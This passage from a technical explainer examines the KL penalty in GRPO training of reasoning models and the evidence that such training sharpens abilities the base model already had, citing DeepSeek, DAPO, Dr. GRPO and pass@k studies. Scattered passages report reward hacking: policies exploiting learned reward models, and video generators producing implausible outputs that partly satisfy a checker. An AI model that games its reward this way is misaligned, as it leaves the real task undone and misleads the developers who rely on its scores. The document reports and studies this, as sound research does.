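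Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token gets the advantage of its whole answer, so a bad step in a correct solution is reinforced too. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the KL term contributes to the policy's gradient.

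The training program often updates the policy several times on the same batch of answers. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that wrote them, so GRPO computes a ratio ρ for each token: its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. As in PPO, a token with advantage A then contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

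The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.50 when the policy generated it, the token's contribution stops growing once its probability rises to 0.60 in a correct answer or falls to 0.40 in a wrong one. Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but updates driven by other tokens can still push the probability past the limit.

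From each token's contribution, GRPO subtracts β times an estimate of the KL divergence:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

Here π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The estimate is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. For a token at 0.50 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model, it is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1 = 0.193. Its average over the policy's samples equals the KL divergence, but using it as a loss term biases the gradient. Some later recipes are meant to correct this bias. The program averages the result over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group.

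RLHF programs had usually subtracted the penalty from the reward. *DeepSeekMath* moved it into the loss to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantages. DeepSeek later gave another reason for the move, which was that a penalty inside the reward adds up over the whole answer and so can discourage long answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the penalty, because it scales up the rewards but not the KL term. In the group of eight, a nominal β of 0.04 is equivalent to about 0.04 × 0.433 = 0.017 without normalisation. For a group of 16 answers with one correct, the standard deviation is 0.24. With rewards of 0 and 1 it never exceeds 0.5, so GRPO at least halves the effective penalty and weakens it most on the hardest and easiest problems.

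DeepSeek used β = 0.04 for the mathematics model. The base model had already been fine-tuned on worked solutions, and the rewards came from a learned reward model, so the traditional case for a penalty still applied. The trained model correctly answered 88.2% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K and 51.7% of the competition problems in MATH.

### The penalty of 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

A year later, DeepSeek cut the coefficient β to 0.001, one-fortieth of that value. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. They used a rule-based reward that gave equal weight to accuracy (a correct final answer or a program that passed tests) and format (reasoning placed between the right tags). They avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they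 had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. They also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which loosened the KL penalty further.

The run lasted 10,400 updates. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches.

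R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues attributed the mixing to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. For the follow-up model, DeepSeek-R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance.

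They fixed the problem by changing the reward and did not report trying a larger β, which might not have worked. If the base model already gave mixed-language text a fair probability, a KL penalty would have done little against it, as with the carbon-heavy molecules in Jaques and colleagues' experiment.

DeepSeek-R1's final stage of reinforcement learning kept most of the earlier settings but added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Guo and colleagues used those rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. They therefore relied on early stopping to protect against errors in the learned rewards. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had tested early stopping as a substitute for a KL penalty.

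### Three recipes without a penalty

Researchers outside DeepSeek soon tried to reproduce R1-Zero, and several left out the KL penalty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept PPO and its value model in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* but used neither a KL term nor an entropy bonus. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models directly from their pretrained versions. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no separate reward for format.

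Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, 92.2% on MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH) and 55.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek's model, trained from the same base model with R1-Zero's method, scored 47.0%, 91.6% and 55.0%. The margins are small, but Hu and colleagues needed a tenth as many training steps.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. They first ran plain GRPO and scored 30 on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47. One problem was entropy collapse, a fast fall in the randomness of the policy's outputs, which made the sampled answers in some groups nearly identical. Identical answers earn identical rewards, so they have zero advantage and the policy learns nothing from them.

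Yu and colleagues traced part of the collapse to clipping. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restricts unlikely tokens, which the policy needs for exploration, but lets likely ones approach certainty. In the team's runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

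To fix this, the team raised the upper limit to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, because lowering it would let the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall to zero. A token at 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128. This small difference compounds over rounds of sampling. If each round took the token exactly to its limit, it would need 22 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. With the higher upper limit, the policy's entropy stopped collapsing.

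The full recipe, DAPO, reached 50 on AIME 2024 in half as many steps as DeepSeek's run. The paper reports the score after each addition:

| Recipe, with each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight every token equally, whatever the length of its answer | 42 |
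| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

No row in DAPO's table covers the KL term. DAPO has no KL penalty, but the paper does not state what coefficient the plain GRPO run used, so the table cannot show whether removing the penalty helped, hurt or made no difference. The final score does show that a run without the penalty can match or beat DeepSeek's run.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set β to zero and removed two divisions from GRPO that they argued bias training. Dividing by an answer's length reduces the punishment per token for long wrong answers, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their version, Dr. GRPO, took 27 hours on eight GPUs,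 and the model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024.

### The case for removing it

Liu and colleagues argued most explicitly that rule-based rewards remove one reason for the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues had used a penalty partly because a learned reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. A rule that compares a final answer with the known one works equally well on any text.

The argument for dropping the penalty covers only what the rule checks. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, which made the reasoning harder to use but did not make the final answers wrong. Rules can also be incomplete. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes video generators that learned to solve mazes under a programmed reward. Without the penalty (β = 0), training could produce visually implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the checker. A constant β of 0.04 kept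 the videos plausible while the success rate improved. The case for dropping the penalty is strongest for the tasks Liu and colleagues trained on, because a single number at the end of a mathematics problem leaves much less room for such exploits than a maze video.

Yu and colleagues gave a different reason for dropping the KL penalty. They wrote that it is unnecessary because a policy can move far from its base model as it learns long reasoning. But a large move shows only that there was divergence for a penalty to reduce. To show that the penalty is harmful, one would also need to show that good reasoning requires the move.

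In principle, a model can become always correct without moving far from its reference model. Keeping only the reference model's correct answers produces such a model, and its KL divergence from the reference is only ln(1/p) nats, where p is the reference model's success rate. That is 1.9 nats at R1-Zero's starting AIME average of 15.6%, and 13.8 nats for a problem solved once in a million attempts.

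Actual training takes a less direct route. The distance adds up over the tokens of an answer, so small changes in style can incur a large penalty when answers are long. A policy that differs from its reference model by 0.05 nats per token is 500 nats away over a 10,000-token answer. In the objective without normalisation, the penalty is then 0.5 at β = 0.001 and 20 at β = 0.04, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The argument of Yu and colleagues is therefore strong against the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath* but much weaker against the one in R1-Zero, whose team also kept replacing the reference model.

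The KL penalty also takes memory and computation, because the reference model has to stay available and process every sampled answer. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes 64 gigabytes. The policy being trained commonly needs about eight times as much, because the program also stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages. DeepSeek's software frees memory on the graphics processors by moving idle models to ordinary memory or disk.

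Removing the reference model probably saves little time. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus for answers that are much easier to predict with the question than without it. Computing the bonus takes one extra pass through a model for each answer, about as much computation as running the reference model. Over 200 steps with a 4-billion-parameter model, their method took 46.6 GPU-hours and GRPO took 48.1. Their method produced shorter answers, which saved more time than the extra pass added. Sampling the answers took about two-thirds of the time in both cases.

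Hu and colleagues also mention convenience. Without a penalty there is one less setting to tune and less code to maintain.

### What still restrains the policy

A run with β = 0 still has several restraints, and the early recipes combined them differently:

| Training run | β | Learning rate | Updates per round of sampling | Range of the ratio before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | 0.000001 | 1 | no effect |
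| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | 0.001 | 0.000003 | 16 | up to 11 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 0 | 0.000001 | 1 | no effect |
| DAPO | 0 | 0.000001 | 16 | 0.8 to 1.28 |

Clipping matters only when the program updates the policy more than once on the same answers. During the first update, the policy is still the one that generated the answers, so every ratio is 1. Hu and colleagues set ε to 0.2 but made one policy update per round of sampling, so clipping did nothing in their main runs. In a separate test, they got higher reward from fresh samples than from reusing a batch for several updates.

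In the first stage of DeepSeek-R1, the clipping parameter ε was 10, so a token's probability could rise to eleven times its old value before clipping took effect. Clipping put no limit on how far it could fall, because the lower bound on the ratio of new to old probability, 1 − ε, was negative. Guo and colleagues found that a smaller ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one risked instability. DAPO dropped the KL penalty but kept much tighter clipping.

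Clipping compares the policy only with a recent version of itself, so it slows the policy's change but doesn't keep it near the base model. With a limit of 1.28 times per round, a token's probability can grow about 140-fold in 20 rounds.

The learning rate sets a firmer limit on how far the weights can move. Hu and colleagues used a version of Adam, an optimizer that moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Their 32-billion-parameter model received about 1,200 updates, so a typical weight could have moved by only about 0.0012 even if every step had gone in the same direction.

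On-policy sampling also restrains the policy, because training can directly reinforce only answers that the current policy generates. Once every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are zero and the group does not change the policy. Developers also limit the number of training steps.

These restraints are not always enough. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with GRPO, giving a reward only at the end of each attempt. The baseline used clipping and a KL penalty of 0.04. There was no reference model, so the penalty was measured against the policy that had generated the samples. Without it, training collapsed and the error rate rose over time. The paper attributes the benefit to more stable training when the same samples are reused for several updates. This is a reason to limit how far the policy moves in each round of updates, but it does not require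 keeping the policy near its original base model.

### Training with and without the penalty

Hu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average score on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, and its answers lengthened the most. Both forms of the penalty slowed training. In a similar test, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model also did better without a KL term in the loss. The paper shows these results as training curves and does not estimate how much repeated runs would vary.

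Han and colleagues give exact figures for a smaller model, the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it for 500 steps with GRPO, a version of GRPO that rewards short answers, and their own method. They ran each method with β = 0.001 and then with no penalty, and tested the model on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy, β = 0.001 | Average accuracy, β = 0 | Average length in tokens, β = 0.001 | Average length in tokens, β = 0 |
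|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.37% | 53.97% | 763 | 779 |
| GRPO with a reward for brevity | 52.64% | 52.82% | 572 | 634 |
| Self-aligned reward | 54.13% | 53.31% | 602 | 560 |

Removing the penalty raised the average for two methods and lowered it for the third. The largest change was 0.82 points, compared with a gain of about 12 points from GRPO training. With test sets this size, the choice of questions gives each average a standard error of about 0.4 points, before counting differences between training runs. The table is therefore good evidence that a penalty of 0.001 mattered little to accuracy here, but it is too noisy to show which setting was better.

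Han and colleagues suggest that the signs differ because, without the penalty, each policy follows its dominant reward more closely. That reward is correctness for GRPO and, for their method, the bonus, which favours concise answers. The lengths fit this explanation, but three small differences are weak evidence.

A larger coefficient does have clear effects. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied how to train a strong model to reason in a way that a weaker one can follow and continue. One of its comparisons was GRPO with a KL penalty towards the model from before reinforcement learning. At β = 0.001, accuracy was about the same as for GRPO without the penalty, and the weaker model was no better at continuing the reasoning. At β = 0.1, the strong model's text became more predictable to the weaker one, but the strong model's accuracy fell by more than five points.

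Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied how the KL penalty can hinder learning. They pretrained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. The only reward was 1 for a correct final answer. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model had to handle the extra digit but tended to continue as if the number were shorter. A mistake at any of them always led to a wrong answer. The pretrained model was noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

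Despite the paper's title, Vassoyan and colleagues kept the penalty but varied its weight from token to token. They multiplied each token's penalty by a power of the pretrained model's certainty, which is 1 when the model gives all the probability to one next token and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. With a power of 10, a certainty of 0.8 would cut the penalty to about a tenth of its full size.

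The model learned eight-digit addition much better with this version than with a uniform penalty. Under the uniform penalty, the probability of the right choice at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to where it had started. A uniform penalty can therefore undo the changes that matter most, at least in a very small model on a simple task. The experiment did not include training without a penalty. The weighting would fail where the pretrained model gives a wrong token high probability, since the penalty stays strong there.

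In other settings, a looser penalty lowers performance. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move through a scene until it reached a target viewpoint. After fine-tuning on examples, the model succeeded 24.8% of the time. GRPO lowered this to 15.0% with β = 0.05 and to 9.4% with β = 0.01, so the stronger penalty reduced the damage from training but did not prevent it.

### Published recipes in 2026

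Recipes with and without a KL penalty both appeared in 2026. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used GRPO without the penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, for 200 steps. It kept the clipping limit ε at 0.2 and added a small entropy bonus. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also removed the penalty, setting its coefficient β to 0, and used DAPO's clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28.

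Other papers kept the term. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) used β = 0.005 in a method that trains without known correct answers and so has a less reliable reward. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) has a KL term towards the base model in its objective. *Target Policy Optimization* added a penalty of 0.001 when it trained language models on GSM8K, and *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes 0.001 as the documented default. These examples are too few to estimate what share of recipes use β = 0, but they show that setting it to zero had become an ordinary choice, though not a universal one.

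The practice had also spread to rewards that the original argument didn't cover. Liu and colleagues had justified removing the penalty on the grounds that a rule, unlike a learned judge, stays accurate however far the policy moves. But *AdvancedMathBench* trained a model to check mathematical proofs using another language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the judge, which graded each attempt on a four-level scale.

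## Evidence that training sharpens what the base model can already do

Training sharpens a model when it raises the probability of answers the base model could already produce, without adding new ones. Sharpening can improve a single-attempt test score as much as learning a new method would, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from that score alone. Most of the evidence comes from giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem.

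### Counting the problems solved in k attempts

Evaluators usually average pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Since s is unknown, evaluators draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

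The fraction is the share of sets of k answers, chosen from the n, that contain no correct answer. If two of 200 samples are correct, pass@100 is 1 − (100 × 99)/(200 × 199), or about 0.75. When k equals n, the estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1, so a pass@k curve is noisiest at its right-hand end.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 30% of attempts and the second on 5%. After training, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

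| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 5 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model covers more problems and overtakes it at five attempts. When the curves cross like this, training has made some problems harder for the model to solve. The crossing does not show whether the success rate on those problems fell to zero or just became too low to detect in k attempts. Pass@k also does not distinguish between different methods of solving the same problem.

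Short answers also allow a model to raise its pass@k score by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average and have a pass@1024 of 64%. Guessing helps a model more if it produces many different answers than if it repeats the same one, and base models usually produce more varied answers than trained models do.

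### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for sharpening in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared publicly released models trained with verifiable rewards against the models they started from.

| Task | Starting models | Trained versions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Pretrained Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
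| Programming | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The team's own GRPO run | MathVista, MathVision |

Oat-Zero is the model that Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO. Both models in each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens on most tests.

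The trained models led on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per question. On AIME 2024, the trained models began nearly 30 points ahead but fell behind with more attempts. Programming and visual reasoning tasks showed the same pattern.

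The models solved mostly the same problems before and after training. The pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others. In a listed range of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems, those a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also removed 12 AIME problems that the base model sometimes answered correctly without writing any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 still crossed. On the hardest of those 18, the base model had sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The programming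 results are less likely to be guesses, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

The team measured perplexity to test whether the trained models reasoned in new ways. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a text has low perplexity when a model assigns its tokens high probability. They sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model for each of two AIME problems. The trained model's answers had perplexities under the base model similar to those of the base model's own most likely answers.

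This test could easily miss an important change. Suppose that in a 1,000-token solution, the base model would choose one decisive token only once in a million attempts. That token multiplies the solution's perplexity by exp(13.8/1,000), an increase of only 1.4%. Vassoyan and colleagues' addition experiment depended on a few such tokens. The perplexity result shows that the trained model writes in a style typical of the base model, but an average over tokens cannot show that the base model could already have produced every step. The test also covered only two problems, which is a very small sample.

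Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. Yue's team tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve stayed well above that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at every k, while the curve of the version trained by reinforcement learning crossed the base model's. A network of this size could therefore learn to do more than the base model could, but reinforcement learning had not extended its abilities in this way.

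### Coverage with and without a penalty

Yue's team also trained models themselves to compare six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) under equal conditions. They removed the KL term from all six to avoid constraining what the model could learn. Each run started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and used 2,000 competition problems, with 821 others held back for testing. The algorithms produced similar results, and on the held-back problems the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

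Longer training made the loss of coverage worse, as the GRPO run shows:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At step 150, pass@1 on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had fallen by only 0.8 points, a net loss of about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. Most of the drop in pass@256 in this run therefore came while the policy was fitting its training set.

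*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) uses this pattern to raise an objection (RLVR means reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In its experiments, some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a growing number of others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, whereas training on problems with more successes could lower it. Total pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

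Yue and colleagues repeated their GRPO run with a KL penalty (β = 0.001). Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. One comparison at one coefficient is weak evidence that a penalty reduces coverage, though it counts against the idea that the models lost coverage because developers had removed the penalty. It also fits the theory, in which the penalised optimum itself loses no coverage.

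Two other changes helped a little. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature makes its choices more random. Doing so until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model, so low entropy explains only part of the gap.

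### Training reinforces only what it samples

On-policy training can directly reinforce a correct answer only after the policy has produced it. If a correct answer has probability 0.0001, a group of 16 samples contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%. When a group contains only wrong answers, the problem adds nothing to the policy gradient. Setting the KL coefficient β to zero removes the pull towards the reference model, but such a group still has no correct answer to reinforce.

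| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in one group of 16 | Chance of a success in 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 27% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 3.1% |

The argument's weak point is the table's assumption that the success rate stays fixed. The same network handles every problem, so training on easier problems can raise its success rate on a harder one. If practice on two-step problems raises the success rate on a three-step problem from 0.0001 to 0.01, training can begin to reinforce correct solutions to the three-step problem directly. The sampling limit is strictest for a problem that has nothing in common with the ones the policy already solves.

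Shared weights can also do harm, because updates from other problems keep changing the policy while a rare solution goes unsampled and unprotected. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) divided 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them and trained with GRPO under three random seeds. The fragile problems were those the base model could solve only by repeated sampling. The paper's remedy keeps the policy close to the base model's distribution on those problems and lets training sharpen the others.

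### The support argument

The sampling limit has a stricter form, though taken literally it hardly restricts a language model. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a probability above zero. Training cannot add an answer outside the base model's support, because that answer is never sampled and so never rewarded. But the softmax function that produces a language model's token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite answer is in the support.

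Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore count a question as part of a model's empirical support if at least one of a fixed number n of sampled answers passes the checker. If each answer passes with probability s, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. Comparing the base and trained models on each question shows how many questions training added to the support, how many it removed and how many it left unchanged.

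The definition depends on n and on how the program samples. Even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 0.04%. The evaluations also sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step. An answer that needs any other token cannot appear, however many samples the program draws, even though the model gives it some probability.

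The team used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question for most mathematics comparisons, at least 1,024 for other subjects, and 256 for the OLMo model.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
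| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B, mathematics only | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. If training had changed nothing, we would expect roughly equal gains and losses. The differences for Phi-4 and OLMo are small enough to be chance, but those for the other four models are too large. The base models had also solved most of the questions already, so there were more to lose than to gain. ProRL lost 175 questions and gained 48, but these were 6.8% of the questions its base model had solved and 5.7% of those it had failed, so the rates were much closer than the counts.

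Training made success far more reliable on the shared questions. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for its base model, and both reached 100% by 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, 40% to 30%.

Some of the models in these comparisons were trained with a KL penalty and some without. ProRL used one, and its developers repeatedly replaced the reference model. DAPO has no KL penalty. When Wu, Xuan and colleagues used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. The recipes differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot measure the penalty's effect, but coverage shrank both with and without it.

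They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with DAPO and, separately, by imitating written solutions. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% on the first attempt, against 36.0% for imitation. After 256 attempts, DAPO reached 55.2%, against 66.9% for imitation and 63.2% for the base model. This comparison is cleaner than Yue's contrast with distillation because both methods used the same starting model and the same problems. Imitation trains the model on solutions that it would rarely or never have sampled itself.

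Final-answer checks remain a weakness, because among thousands of sampled answers even a rare false acceptance can put a question into a model's support. After DAPO training, the entropy of a 32-billion-parameter model's final answers fell from 1.61 to 0.61 nats, so the base model spread its answers over more values and had more chances to guess correctly. Wu and Xuan's team also cite work that counts an answer as correct only if its reasoning is correct too. Trained models do better on that measure.

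### Sharpening without training

If sharpening explains the gains, sampling differently from the base model should produce similar ones. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing answers from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method doesn't use a reward or known correct answers.

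The power distribution differs from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can start with step A, which has one continuation, or step B, which has two. The answer through A has probability 0.44, and the two through B have 0.28 each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives A a weight of 0.44² = 0.19 and B a weight of 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.16, so A, the start of the single most likely answer, becomes the more likely first step. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent makes B more likely, because it squares B's total probability, giving 0.56² = 0.31 against 0.19 for A.

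Computing the rescaling factor would require summing over all possible answers. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a draft, picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the base model. The program does this ten times for every block of 192 tokens.

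| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power distribution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

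On MATH500, the method recovered 87% of GRPO's gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It did better than GRPO on HumanEval, a set of programming problems unlike GRPO's training data. Its pass@k on MATH500 was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k. The method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer.

Lowering the temperature alone recovered two-thirds of GRPO's gain on MATH500 for the same model, so much of the apparent benefit of training came from comparing the trained model with a base model sampled at an unfavourable temperature. The Phi results are less informative than they look, because GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming. The experiment shows that sharpening can produce most of the gain, but it does not prove that GRPO works by sharpening, since two methods can reach similar scores in different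 ways. GRPO's own answers provide more direct support, because they clustered where the base model's probabilities were highest.

### Training on one example

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, sampling 1,024 answers to it in every round. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems gave 73.6% on MATH500 and an average of 35.9%.

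That example was a geometry problem. The team looked more closely at an algebra problem that worked about as well on MATH500. It asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. Before training, the model usually carried out every step correctly except the last, a cube root. The answer key gave 12.8, though the correct value is closer to 12.7. Of 128 answers from the base model, 58% gave 12.7 and 6% gave 12.8. Scores rose in every branch of mathematics tested, and one algebra problem cannot teach geometry or probability, so the knowledge behind those gains must have been in the model already.

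Using the sail problem, the team then varied the training signal and reported the best checkpoint from each run:

| Training signal | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% |
| Policy gradient, rewarding 12.8 | 71.8% |
| The same, with weight decay | 71.4% |
| The same, with weight decay and a KL penalty | 70.8% |
| The same, with weight decay, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus | 74.8% |
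| Full method, but rewarding the wrong answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Full method, but rewarding 929725, which the model almost never gives | 64.4% |
| Entropy bonus alone, with no reward | 63.4% |

The default KL coefficient was β = 0.001, and adding the penalty made no significant difference. Late in training, the policy's answers to the one problem it was trained on turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, even though the KL penalty was active. Its answers to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

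Training with only an entropy bonus and no reward produced 27 of the roughly 38 points gained. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, both with one example and with the full dataset, to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. They argue that some examples, including the sail problem, add more than that. The gains were much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from another family, which rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem and only to 43.2% with all 1,209 problems.

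### What changes inside the model

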